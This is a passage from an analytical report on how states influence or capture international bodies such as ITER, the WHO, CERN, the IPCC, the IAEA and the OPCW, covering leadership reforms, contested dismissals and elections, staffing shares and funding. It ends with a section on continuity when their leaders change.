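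*The ITER Project* (Bigot, 2016) lists all eleven recommendations. The assessors wanted a "project culture", fewer senior managers, less bureaucracy and a realistic schedule. They told the Council to align the interests of the central organisation with those of the agencies, and to hold the Director-General accountable for resolving conflicts. They also told it to speed up the move to a new Director-General, although the incumbent, Osamu Motojima, had more than a year left in his term. Physics Today cited a Senate source who said the assessors also urged the Council to stop reserving key technical posts for particular nations.

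In February 2014 the Council accepted all the recommendations and restricted the report to a small group of readers. The Council's chair, Robert Iotti, explained that people who did not know the ITER agreement might take the report as proof of a major failure. The New Yorker soon published the report's executive summary.

Other members had some reason to be suspicious of three American assessors, since US senators were looking for a way out of the project. But an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. The evidence is less clear on how much of the trouble was Motojima's fault. He said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best people because of their nationality. Iotti said Motojima had always had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Both could be right, because under the agreement the Council appoints senior staff on the Director-General's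 proposal. Motojima could refuse to propose a weak candidate, but he needed the Council's approval to appoint a strong one.

### What Bigot asked for

Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, accepted the job on condition that he have full authority over the project. The members agreed to an action plan before he took office in March 2015. Without amending the treaty, the Council gave him powers that it had been using, or failing to use, itself.

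Under the new arrangement described in Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* (2015), Bigot could make any technical decision he believed to be in the project's interest. He and the heads of the seven agencies sat on an Executive Project Board that met at least once a month. If an agency head still objected to a design change, the Council had to settle the dispute quickly. Iotti said such arguments could previously go on for months. Bigot would fill top posts on merit, and only his choice of two deputies needed the Council's approval.

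Bigot also got a reserve fund. If a design change forced an agency to alter a component, he could now compensate it without going back to seven governments. He thought a project like ITER needed a reserve of about 20% of fabrication costs, but the members gave him "several percent" of the cost of the components. Fourteen experts who reviewed the project for the Council in April 2016 found the fund's rules too narrow, because the rules left him little freedom to spend it on preventing problems.

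The agencies remained separate legal entities and controlled their own costs. In the foreword to ITER's annual report for 2015, the Council's chair still described a central organisation responsible for the design and seven agencies holding the members' money. Bigot could now win disputes over parts, but the people making them still worked for other organisations.

Claessens, a former ITER spokesman, cautions about concentrating power in this way. He writes that Bigot liked to dismiss people with immediate effect, and that the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff complaints, had ruled against ITER in several cases. As a former employee, he may not be entirely neutral, but a leader who can replace managers quickly can also replace them unfairly.

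### Dates and costs before and after

When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected ITER to operate in 2016 and to cost €5 billion to build, according to CORDIS. The table shows the plans that followed. ITER will eventually fuse deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, so operation with both is the real test of the machine.

| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Cost |
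|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2020 | About 2027 | About €13 billion in all, extrapolated from the EU's share |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | €4.6 billion more to complete the first stage |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

The cost figures come from Kramer's *ITER costs are pinned down, with caveats* (Physics Today, 2016) and Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The figures are hard to add up because each member keeps its own accounts for the parts it makes.

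ITER's delay is less serious than the nine-year slip in first operation suggests. ITER (2024) explains that the 2025 start would have been a brief test at a tiny fraction of full current, in a machine missing important parts. The 2034 start will use a much more complete reactor. Full current has slipped by three years, from 2033 to 2036, and deuterium-tritium operation by four.

Bigot's reforms probably kept the project alive. In 2014 a Senate subcommittee voted to pull the United States out, but two years later the US Energy Secretary, Ernest Moniz, recommended staying in at least through the 2018 fiscal year, according to the American Institute of Physics. ITER had also lacked a single schedule, and Bigot's staff produced one covering more than 200,000 activities. The Council's reviewers found it complete and reported that performance had improved substantially over the previous year.

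The reforms did not make ITER's dates reliable. The same reviewers warned that the schedule contained no allowance for problems. The target became December 2025, the earliest possible start date. Almost two years after that review, ITER's Director-General told Congress that the project was still on its agreed schedule and cost. By October 2020, ITER had admitted that it could not meet the 2025 date.

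ITER blames the pandemic, the difficulty of making components that nobody had made before, optimistic planning, and quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture". The pandemic would have delayed the project under any management. Project culture is a more awkward explanation, because assessors had put it first on their list of concerns in 2013 and Bigot told Congress in 2016 that those concerns were fixed. He had warned in 2015 that it was too late and too costly to undo the decision to split work on the vacuum vessel, and inspectors later found faults in some of its sectors. The project's most important contracts already existed when he took control.

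Comparing the plans gives only weak evidence that control helped. Deuterium-tritium operation slipped by about eight years between the 2010 and 2016 plans and by four between the 2016 and 2024 plans. But much of the earlier slip had happened before Bigot arrived, and the 2016 plan only made it official. No comparison can show what would have happened under the old arrangements, though ITER might well have lost a member.

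Bigot died in office in 2022. His successor, Pietro Barabaschi, reorganised the project again and renegotiated major contracts. Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, reports two years of unprecedented efficiency in schedule and cost, but this is management's own account of its work, as Bigot's was. Barabaschi does have one advantage over his predecessors, in that cash made up nearly two thirds of the contributions in ITER's 2024 accounts, probably because work has been moving from members' factories to the building site, where the Director-General's own staff are in charge.

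### The WHO's regional directors

The WHO's members pay in money, so its Director-General doesn't have ITER's problem with suppliers, but does have one with senior staff. Each of the six regions has its own office, committee of governments and director. Under Article 52 of the WHO Constitution, the Executive Board appoints a regional director in agreement with the regional committee. In practice, the region's governments vote and the Board confirms their choice, while the Director-General has no vote.

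A regional director therefore owes the job to a few dozen health ministers, and needs their support again for a second term. Regional offices also oversee most of the WHO's country offices, which deal directly with governments during an outbreak. The Americas office is even more independent, because it is also the Pan American Health Organization, which is older than the WHO and collects its own contributions.

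In October 2014, during the Ebola epidemic, the Associated Press obtained an internal WHO document that described the heads of the African country offices as politically motivated appointments by the regional director, Luis Sambo. Sambo did not answer to Margaret Chan in Geneva, so even if she had declared an emergency sooner, she would have had limited control over the WHO's staff in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

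Takeshi Kasai's dismissal shows how far headquarters can act against a regional director. Kasai, a Japanese doctor, became the WHO's director for the Western Pacific in 2019. In late 2021 staff complained to the WHO's leadership of racist and abusive behaviour, and some accused him of passing sensitive information to Japan's government. He denied being racist or leaking information but accepted that he had been hard on his staff. In August 2022 Tedros put him on leave and had the deputy Director-General, Zsuzsanna Jakab, take over the office in Manila.

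After investigators found misconduct, the region's governments voted on dismissing Kasai, reportedly with a narrow majority in favour, and the Executive Board then agreed to end the appointment. Tedros told staff of the decision in March 2023. No regional director had lost the job this way before. In July 2025 Tedros also put Saima Wazed, the director for South-East Asia, on leave after Bangladesh's anti-corruption commission brought cases against her.

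The Director-General can open an investigation, remove a regional director from duty and appoint a temporary replacement, but can't dismiss a regional director alone. The Kasai case took about seventeen months from the complaints to the dismissal, and it concerned personal misconduct, with evidence from staff and investigators. A Director-General who thought a regional director was running a poor epidemic response would have a far weaker case to put to the governments that elected that director. Tedros also couldn't choose Kasai's permanent successor, Saia Ma'u Piukala of Tonga, who was elected by the region's governments.

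In 1993, UN inspectors proposed letting the Director-General nominate regional directors for the Board to confirm after consulting the region. Governments did not adopt the proposal, and their reasons were not only selfish. A director whom Pacific islands helped to elect is more likely to respond to them than one chosen in Geneva, and a regional office that can act independently is useful when headquarters is wrong. The present arrangement also limits the damage that a captured Director-General could do. In an emergency, however, it means that the Director-General raises the alarm but does not command most of the staff who have to respond.

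### Cash at CERN

CERN's members pay in cash, roughly in proportion to national income, and the Director-General's staff spend the money. The Council can reject the team of directors that the Director-General proposes, but no member has the right to fill a particular directorate post.

CERN divided the work on the LHC's main magnets between countries, as ITER did with its vacuum vessel. French, Italian and German companies each made about a third of the 1,232 large magnets that bend the beams. But they all worked to CERN's design and used superconducting cable that CERN supplied, and CERN was the customer. CERN could therefore pay for any change its engineers wanted from a single budget, without consulting a foreign ministry.

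CERN has had some experience of ITER's method too, because the United States, Japan and other non-members supplied parts of the LHC in kind. In March 2007 supports in a magnet from Fermilab, an American laboratory, broke during a pressure test in the tunnel, and engineers from both laboratories devised a repair within months. It helped that the parts supplied in kind were a small share of the machine and that CERN could assign its own people to the problem.

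### Whether states would pay without national shares

ITER's defenders can argue that governments would not have paid for the reactor without a share of the work, and that a badly managed reactor is better than an unfunded one. American law supports their argument. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), the 2005 act that authorised US participation requires the American share of high-technology components to be at least proportionate to the American contribution. The act also bars the US from paying for cost overruns on parts made in other countries, which makes it difficult to pool the risks. Even with those guarantees, Senator Dianne Feinstein complained in 2015 about spending $1.2 billion on a project "in another country", so she seems unlikely to have voted for a cash transfer.

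CERN's members have paid cash for seventy years without owning a share of the machine, but they also want contracts for their own companies, and CERN's purchasing rules take this into account. When the lowest bid comes from a country that already wins plenty of CERN's business, a company from a country that wins too little can take the contract by matching that price, provided its own bid was within 20% of it. Members' industries get some return, and CERN still pays the lowest price for a part it specified.

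Bigot thought the comparison unfair for another reason. He pointed out that CERN's members are all European, similar in culture, and used to the same standards, while ITER has to satisfy suppliers in Korea, India and China. ITER's members are also industrial rivals who hope to sell fusion reactors one day, so they want the knowledge as much as the contracts. Most of the non-members who helped build the LHC also preferred to send equipment, which supports this point.

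Contributions in kind can work without a strong leader, though. The collaborations that built ATLAS and CMS, the LHC's two largest detectors, got most of their parts from universities and laboratories in dozens of countries. Their elected leaders could not dismiss anybody at those institutes. But the physicists who made the parts needed the finished detector for their own research, so a faulty component hurt their own work. By contrast, an ITER agency that delivers its components to specification has met its obligation even if the reactor starts ten years late.

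## How states try to capture these bodies

National capture means that one state turns a body to its own interests against the body's mandate. People often use the word more loosely, for any decision in which a large state got its way. ITER's seven members openly divided the reactor's parts and the senior posts among themselves, which is not capture in the narrower sense.

### Capture, influence and leaving

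Most government pressure on international bodies is ordinary influence, which these bodies exist partly to channel. In 2024 a German official said publicly that Germany, CERN's largest contributor, could not afford the laboratory's plan for a much bigger collider. CERN may build a smaller one as a result. But its mandate doesn't oblige member states to pay for every project physicists want, and the Council's job includes deciding what those states can afford.

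A state that leaves a body withdraws its money and experts, and often its data, which may force the body to drop work the state disliked. But the state also gives up its vote, and the remaining members can keep publishing work it opposed. Threatening to leave gives a government more control than leaving does, because it can still withhold those resources.

A rough test for capture is whether the body would have found or done the same thing if the state had presented the same evidence and arguments but had little power. Power here means the state's share of the budget, the votes it can bring along, and anything else it has that the body needs. The test has limits, because powerful states often have better evidence too. The United States, unlike Malta, can photograph a suspicious building by satellite, so inspectors may rely on American photographs because they are the best information available.

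The effect of a state's power on a body is easiest to see when a weak state and a strong one have put the same body in a similar position. In September 2019 Tanzania would not give the WHO details of several suspected Ebola cases, and the WHO said so publicly. Four months later China was slow to share data on the new coronavirus. WHO officials complained about this in internal meetings, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press, while the organisation publicly praised China's openness.

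China had released the virus's genetic sequence in January, whereas Tanzania had supplied almost nothing, and WHO officials thought praise was the most likely way to get more information from Beijing. Still, the WHO had much more to lose by embarrassing China, and it is hard to believe this did not affect its tone. It is less clear whether this also affected the decision on 23 January not to declare an emergency, since the outside experts on the Emergency Committee were split as well.

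### Replacing the IPCC's Chair in 2002

Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had worked in the Clinton administration, became Chair of the IPCC in 1997. On 6 February 2001, in the third week of George W. Bush's presidency, the ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol faxed a memo to the White House Council on Environmental Quality that included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" According to Climate Files' *2001 ExxonMobil's Randol Memo to White House on IPCC Team*, Randol also named three officials left over from the Clinton years and asked whether they still had influence. He recommended Richard Lindzen and John Christy, two well-known sceptics of mainstream climate science, for posts managing American participation in the IPCC.

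The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, obtained the memo under freedom of information law and publicised it shortly before the IPCC's election in April 2002. The New York Times reported that Randol had accused Watson of using leaked drafts to further a "personal agenda". ExxonMobil told BBC News that none of its employees had written the memo, that the company had only passed it on, and that it had no official position on who should chair the IPCC.

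The United States did not renominate Watson. Giles (2002) reported that the only nomination to arrive by the 15 March deadline was India's, for Rajendra Pachauri, who ran an energy research institute in New Delhi. European governments and most other industrialised countries later nominated Watson. According to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002), delegates thought the United States switched to Pachauri partly to help relations with India and to claim it was supporting developing countries, but mainly because an IPCC without an American in charge would have less influence in American politics.

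Governments voted by secret ballot in Geneva on 19 April. The IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003) records 76 votes for Pachauri, 49 for Watson and 7 for José Goldemberg of Brazil, with one invalid. A candidate needed 67 to win outright. Even with all of Goldemberg's votes, Watson would have needed eleven of Pachauri's to win. The United States had one vote but may have influenced others. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) described industry lobbyists working with oil-exporting countries in Geneva. Because the ballot was secret, there is no way to count the votes that the United States or the lobbyists changed.

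The best rival explanation is that developing countries wanted a Chair of their own. Their complaint predated the Bush administration, going back to Watson's selection by the IPCC in 1996. Down To Earth's *Taking over* reported at the time that the search committee had produced only one candidate and that India boycotted the meeting after failing to get the election postponed. India nominated Pachauri in September 2001. In Geneva the British delegation proposed that he and Watson share the post, but developing countries rejected the idea. Harlan Watson, who led the American delegation, told the Associated Press that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate and deserved a chance, according to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*.

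The account of Lord Whitty, a British minister, is harder to dismiss as convenient than the American official's, because the British government had campaigned for Watson. In a parliamentary answer six days after the vote (Hansard, 2002), Whitty accepted that oil companies had pressed the White House to drop Watson. He could not tell whether that pressure had been crucial to the American decision, and he thought Pachauri's majority probably reflected the wish for a Chair from a developing country.

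By the small-state test, a small country probably could not have brought about the same choice of Chair. The Europeans nominated Watson after his own government stopped supporting him, and they would have done the same if he had come from a small country. His rival, Pachauri, would then have lacked the most powerful government's help. But the IPCC's findings did not move in the direction that the oil industry wanted. Lord May, a former chief scientist of the British government, had complained in the same debate that the scientific press called Pachauri a "foot dragger". Under Pachauri, the IPCC concluded in 2007 that humans had very likely (more than 90% probability) caused most of the recent warming, whereas the report under Watson had put the probability at more than 66%. Governments re-elected Pachauri by acclamation the following year (IISD, 2008).

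The small-state test does not cover attempts to reduce the attention a body gets. If the delegates were right about Washington's main motive, the administration only needed American newspapers and senators to take less notice of the IPCC. It could achieve that without changing any report, and an Indian Chair may have helped.

### Removing the head of the chemical weapons body

A clearer case happened the same week at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which is not one of the five bodies. The OPCW inspects states under the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Its first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000 the member states unanimously renewed his appointment, a year early, for a term due to end in May 2005.

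On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. He refused, and in March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required two thirds of all the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

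The two results differ largely because the two bodies, like CERN and the IAEA, treated abstentions differently. The full conference needed only two thirds of the states voting yes or no, so 48 out of 55 was easily enough, even though fewer than half of the delegations present had voted to dismiss him. CERN's Convention requires the votes of two thirds of all member states to dismiss a Director-General, and under that rule Bustani would have kept his job.

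Washington accused Bustani of poor financial management, secrecy and ruining staff morale. The OPCW was short of money and had cut inspections, though Bustani blamed members who paid late. He said the Americans wanted him out because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent OPCW inspectors there and made it harder to argue for war. The timing fits both explanations, but the same governments had reappointed him by acclamation less than two years earlier, which counts against the American one. The OPCW replied that some members already had doubts in 2000 and had accepted him because nobody else was standing.

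Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which also covers the OPCW. The OPCW argued that its head was not a staff member and that the dismissal was a political decision that no tribunal could review. The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003. It held that ending an international civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the organisation's highest body does so for political reasons.

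The judges then ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that a fixed term helps protect the head of an organisation, and that letting governments end it whenever they liked would leave officials "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to defend themselves before an independent and impartial body. Bustani had not had that chance, and the conference gave no reason for its decision beyond a lack of confidence in him.

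He won his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he meant to give to the OPCW's programme to help developing countries. He had not asked for his job back, and by the time of the ruling the OPCW had a new Director-General and the invasion of Iraq was over.

A small state could hardly have done this. The United States was the OPCW's largest funder, and according to Bustani it had threatened to withhold its contribution if he stayed. The tribunal wrote that the conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the insistent request of the United States. Saving him would have taken a stronger rule, such as a required hearing before the vote, because a court that rules fifteen months later can only make the dismissal more expensive. The WHO's contract with its Director-General has a similar safeguard. It allows the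 Assembly to end the appointment only for reasons of exceptional gravity and after a hearing, though governments would still make the decision.

The heads of other international bodies must have noticed Bustani's dismissal. It did not visibly deter Mohamed ElBaradei at the IAEA, who contradicted Washington over Iraq less than a year later and survived an American attempt to replace him in 2005.

### Winning over the IAEA's next head

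A government that cannot remove a leader can try to get on good terms with the next one. In October 2009, some weeks before Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei, the American mission in Vienna reported to Washington on its conversations with Amano. The cable, which WikiLeaks obtained and The Guardian published in 2010, described him as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision", from senior appointments to the handling of Iran. He had also warned the Americans that he would have to make concessions to developing countries. A July cable had noted how closely his priorities matched American ones and described the handover as a chance to shape his thinking.

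The best evidence that this mattered is Amano's November 2011 report to the Board on Iran. Its long annex described work that Iran appeared to have done towards a nuclear weapon, most of it before the end of 2003. ElBaradei's staff had assembled much of the same material, but he had reportedly declined to publish it because he did not think the agency had verified enough of it. Critics, including some former IAEA staff, pointed out that little in the annex was new and that much of it came from the intelligence services of a few governments. The United States and its allies used the annex to tighten sanctions.

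But the same staff had wanted to publish before Amano arrived, so he may only have let them do it. He was a Japanese diplomat who had spent much of his career on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, so he may also have agreed with the Americans without being courted. The small-state test does not settle the matter, because the countries with the most power over the agency also had the intelligence.

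Later events are evidence against capture. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the IAEA checked whether Iran was keeping to agreed limits and repeatedly reported that it was. When President Trump refused to certify Iran's compliance in October 2017, Amano stated the same day that Iran was carrying out its commitments, and he kept reporting this after the United States left the deal in May 2018. But by then he had his third term and less need of American votes. Before 2017, his reports had not put him at odds with Washington, because American policy was to support the deal.

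A cable also reflects what an ambassador wanted the State Department to hear. Amano had just won election by a single abstention and needed to work with everyone, so diplomats from developing countries may have left their own meetings with him just as satisfied, but their cables have not been leaked.

### Buying votes at the WHO

Hiroshi Nakajima's re-election as Director-General of the WHO in 1993 led to accusations that Japan, his home country, had used aid and trade to win votes from poorer countries. The WHO itself was also accused of giving contracts to people who would be voting on his re-election.

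In January 1993 the Executive Board chose Nakajima over Mohamed Abdelmoumène, an Algerian who had been his deputy, by 18 votes to 13. The United States and several European governments asked for an inquiry. The WHO's external auditor, who also headed Britain's National Audit Office, found that contracts awarded to Board members and their institutions had increased in the period before the vote. He criticised how the WHO had awarded some of them but did not establish that any Board member had sold a vote. In May the Assembly confirmed Nakajima by 93 votes to 58, unusually strong opposition in a vote that was normally a formality.

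Nakajima's supporters could fairly reply that the governments accusing Japan of pressure were themselves lobbying hard against him, and that one of them supplied the auditor. Many African and Asian countries also preferred a Director-General whom the West disliked. An audit of the WHO's books could not have tested the accusation against Japan, because a government's promises of aid would not appear in them.

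Candidates' governments still make promises, many of them unobjectionable. Budi Gunadi Sadikin made his offer publicly to all small island states, whether or not they voted for him. A private offer of a loan or a fishing contract is different, because the voting state gains from it even if the candidate does the job badly.

The secret ballot gives some protection against vote-buying, since a government that pays for a vote can't check that it got one, but it also makes a sold vote almost impossible to detect afterwards. The number of voters probably matters more than secrecy. In 1993 eighteen Board members were enough to settle the nomination. Under the present rules a buyer would have to win over nearly a hundred governments once the Board has made its shortlist.

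### Placing nationals in senior posts

Governments also compete for jobs below the top. The annual *Yearbook of the United Nations* lists the holders of about 80 senior posts in the UN Secretariat. The usual measure of representation divides each country's share of the posts by its share of the world's population. On that measure, Finland was the most over-represented country from 1947 to 2007, followed by Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Since 1950 Sweden has had about 0.1% of the world's people and 4.3% of the posts. China has averaged about 1% of the posts.

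The American share of the posts fell from over 30% in the early years to far less by 1980, and other Western countries gained most of what the Americans lost. In 2007, Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 47% of the posts, with 12% of the world's population.

Diplomatic effort is the most consistent predictor of a country's share of senior posts. Each additional percentage point of the world's embassies is associated with another 0.6 to 0.7 points of senior posts, even after controlling for differences between countries that do not change over time. Wealth, democracy, foreign aid and military spending also predict success, but less reliably. The size of a country's UN dues explains about 70% of the variation between countries, while population explains only about 11%. This may not mean that money buys posts, because dues follow national income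 almost exactly and rich countries also have more graduates to apply. The embassies themselves may also have little effect, since a government that opens them probably also pushes its candidates harder.

The Nordic countries are a poor example of states capturing these bodies. Other governments may appoint Swedes and Finns because they expect them to be fair, and if so, these appointments are weak evidence of Swedish or Finnish power.

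Michal Parízek's *Control, soft information, and the politics of international organizations staffing* (2017) covers professional staff in general, not just the top posts, at 19 UN bodies. It finds a U-shaped pattern, with both the most powerful states and very poor ones over-represented in many of the bodies. He argues that powerful states want control, while the organisations need staff with "soft information", an understanding of society and institutions in the countries where they work that a visiting expert would lack. His earlier paper on four bodies, *International Organisations' Quest for Information*, found that the poorest countries did best relative to their official quotas at the WHO and least well at the International Monetary Fund. This fits his explanation, since WHO staff have to work inside poor countries' health systems.

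In *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, Parízek and Matthew Stephen found that the staff of UN bodies came to resemble the world's population more closely between 1997 and 2015. Powerful states were the main losers, and the change was greatest in large, well-known organisations.

Whether states are over-represented in senior posts can depend on the measure used. IPI Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* reports that the Security Council's five permanent members took over 20% of senior UN appointments from 1995 to 2022, though they make up less than 3% of the membership. But they have about a quarter of the world's people and pay an even larger share of the UN's budget, so they are under-represented by both of those measures. China accounts for much of the shortfall.

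Having one of its nationals in the top job at an agency seems to help a country win other jobs there. In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's professional staff grew about four percentage points a year faster when one of its nationals was head or deputy head. Its voluntary payments to the agency also rose, and those payments often come with jobs attached. The number of locally hired support staff did not change, which suggests the extra posts were not just a side effect of the agency doing more work in that country. Countries diplomatically close to the leader's also gained.

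UN officials interviewed for *Behind closed doors* (2024) said governments seek influence over these bodies by using their financial contributions, cultivating social networks and grooming candidates years in advance through schools and training posts. The US Government Accountability Office treats this as a contest that America has been losing. Its report *State Department Should Better Assess Its Efforts to Increase Employment of Americans* describes rivals placing their citizens in UN agencies to expand their influence.

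None of this proves that staff serve their home governments once they arrive. Nationality figures can't show that, so it has to be shown through cases, and the most relevant one involves weapons inspectors. The UN Special Commission looked for chemical, biological and missile programmes in Iraq in the 1990s, and it borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence officers had used the commission's equipment to eavesdrop on Iraq's military. Iraq had been saying for years that the inspectors were spies. That December the Security Council replaced the commission with a new one whose inspectors were UN employees. The IAEA also employs its own inspectors, but it takes "cost-free experts" as well, whom governments lend and pay for.

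### Paying for some of the work

In the early 2020s about four fifths of the WHO's income came from voluntary contributions, and donors had earmarked nearly nine tenths of that for particular programmes or countries. The Director-General and the Assembly could therefore decide how to spend only about 30% of the WHO's income. The donors included private organisations as well as governments, and the Gates Foundation was one of the two or three largest.

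Donors paid generously for polio eradication, which took roughly a quarter of the WHO's budget at one point in the 2010s. They were less interested in keeping teams ready for future outbreaks. The budget for outbreak and crisis response fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, and Ebola reached Guinea as the smaller budget began. In September 2014, Margaret Chan, then Director-General, told The New York Times that donors' interests drove her budget.

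A small state couldn't have had this effect, because it had no money to earmark. Still, "capture" seems too strong a word in most cases. The Assembly had approved the programmes that donors paid for, polio eradication was well within the WHO's mandate, and much of the money would have gone elsewhere if donors could not have directed it. The harm is to the work that no donor funds, so a donor can get the WHO to ignore a subject without asking if the other donors aren't interested either.

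In 2022 the World Health Assembly agreed to raise members' compulsory dues in steps so that they cover half of the WHO's core budget by about 2030. That would reduce earmarking but make the WHO more dependent on the few countries with the largest dues. The IAEA funds most of its inspections from its regular budget, which makes it harder for one donor to pay for inspections of a rival.

### When governments walk out

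The United States, which had been the WHO's largest funder, completed its withdrawal in January 2026. One of its stated reasons was that the WHO had failed to show independence from the political influence of member states, by which it meant China. But its departure made the other large members, including China, relatively more important.

The US decision to leave has not obviously changed any WHO position. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group on the origins of Covid reported that the available evidence favoured spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not handed over requested data. The group would have had reason to write that even if the US had not been leaving.

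The IPCC was easier to damage because the United States was also paying for one of its offices. Katherine Calvin, NASA's chief scientist, was co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, and NASA paid for the group's technical support unit. In February 2025 the Trump administration kept American officials away from an IPCC meeting in Hangzhou, and NASA ended the unit's contract and then abolished Calvin's post. She remained co-chair because governments had elected her as an individual, but she no longer had the staff who would have organised the group's work. In January 2026 the administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, along with more than sixty other international bodies.

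American scientists can still take part. When their government stopped nominating authors in 2025, a group of universities arranged to nominate scientists with help from the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society. But the US was also paying for the office behind a third of the assessment, and its budget decision disabled that office. It could do this without a vote or any explanation to the Panel, regardless of who was Chair. The office happened to support the working group whose subject the US government most disliked.

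Governments pushed Russia out of CERN after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russia was never a member, but its institutes had helped build the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status and later decided to let its cooperation agreements lapse. When they ended on 30 November 2024, about 500 scientists working for Russian institutes lost access. Some had already moved to institutes elsewhere. The Council kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory near Moscow that Russia mostly pays for, over Ukraine's objections.

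CERN's action against Russia over Ukraine was not capture by one state, because most European governments acted together. Some physicists argued that it went against CERN's purpose, which includes cooperation across political divides. The small-state test is also awkward for the Council, because CERN took no such step against the United States after the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Its members were divided over that war and nearly united over Ukraine, and the United States was a far bigger partner than Russia, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered. ITER's members kept Russia in, and Russia went on delivering components. The ITER Agreement has no procedure for expelling a member.

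### Which bodies have held up best

The list below ranks the bodies from least to most evidence of capture. The order of the middle three is debatable.

| Rank | Body | Strongest evidence against it | Strongest evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CERN | Years of deadlock in the 1960s over where to build an accelerator | No known case of one state dictating a result or an appointment |
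| 2 | IPCC | Governments cut material from summaries; the US disabled one support unit | Findings grew firmer after the US helped replace the Chair |
| 3 | IAEA | Milder treatment of South Korea than of Iran; the Amano cables | Contradicted the US over Iraq in 2003 and Iran from 2017 |
| 4 | ITER | Nationality decided senior posts, and agencies went around management | No single member could impose its will on the other six |
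| 5 | WHO | Public praise for China in 2020; late Ebola alarm in 2014 | Advice against travel to China and Canada in 2003 |

The IPCC ranks above the IAEA because its authors can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence, and there is no sign that the change of Chair altered what they wrote. Its main weakness is that governments can remove material from the summary, though this usually takes several delegations. The IAEA has faced much heavier pressure, and it would rank first if the ranking measured how well each body withstood the pressure it faced. Its inspectors' findings have a better record than its Board's verdicts, which governments vote on.

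ITER does surprisingly well on the small-state test, because India could hold up a decision as easily as Europe, which pays five times as much. But each member captured a piece of the project, and this delayed it.

The WHO comes last because so many of its doubtful decisions favoured a particular state, and not always a powerful one. In 2014 its officials were reluctant to upset Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. These countries had no money to withhold, but the WHO needed their permission to work on the outbreak there. Any state at the centre of an epidemic has that advantage over the WHO while the epidemic lasts.

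CERN may rank first more because of its subject, particle physics, than because of its rules. Foreign ministries have no stake in the mass of the Higgs boson, so none has tried to influence that finding. Members did fight over where to build a large new accelerator in the 1960s. Five countries offered land, the members could not agree, and in 1968 Britain announced that it would not take part. The Council had the same voting rules then as now, and they did not resolve the dispute. John Adams resolved it in 1970 by redesigning the project so that it could go beside the existing laboratory and use an older machine to feed the new one. This was cheaper and ended the competition over sites. The Council approved the new design in 1971, and Britain rejoined the project.

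The rules still seem to matter. CERN and ITER both build enormous research machines, and neither produces findings that could embarrass a government, yet national interests shaped ITER's design and staffing much more than CERN's. The obvious difference is that CERN's members pay in cash and have no right to particular posts. The comparison is weaker, but still holds, because fusion matters more to industry than particle physics does. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2025) argue more generally, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, that institutional rules can balance the power of strong and weak members when their fortunes change.

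The problem is that governments also choose these bodies' rules. They were willing to give CERN cash and freedom over appointments partly because they had little to lose. States that expected to lose something at ITER insisted on national shares before signing.

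## Continuity when leaders change

Governments get a good chance to redirect an international body when its leader leaves. How much changes then depends on how much of the body's work rested on that one person. Continuity covers three things, and a body can keep one while losing another:

- Continuity of the person means that the same leader, or the same top team, stays in charge.
- Continuity of the programme means that projects, budgets and timetables carry on.
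- Continuity of memory means that the people now in charge can find out how their predecessors did things, and why.

ITER replaced its construction plan two years after losing its Director-General in 2022, although it had kept an experienced deputy. The IPCC has had the same Chair since July 2023, but it came within a month of having no budget in the autumn of 2026.

### Fourteen months' notice at CERN

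Mark Thomson had about fourteen months between his selection and his first day in office. Fabiola Gianotti ran the laboratory during that period, which gave him time to learn the issues and assemble a team of directors.

Thomson also inherited plans that extend past the end of his term. Each year CERN's management gives the Council a medium-term plan for roughly the next five years of spending. That plan falls under the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which the Council first adopted in 2006 and has since revised every six or seven years after consulting physicists across Europe. The latest revision began under Gianotti, and CERN describes its aim as a visionary and concrete plan for the field. Thomson's job is largely to carry out that plan.

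The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) shows how far a project can outlast its leaders. Physicists held the first workshop on it in 1984, the Council approved it in 1994, and its experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN had six Directors-General over those years. But the LHC had the same project leader, the Welsh physicist Lyn Evans, from 1994 until the first beams in 2008, under three of the six. If CERN had also replaced its project leader every five years, the comparison with other bodies might look quite different.

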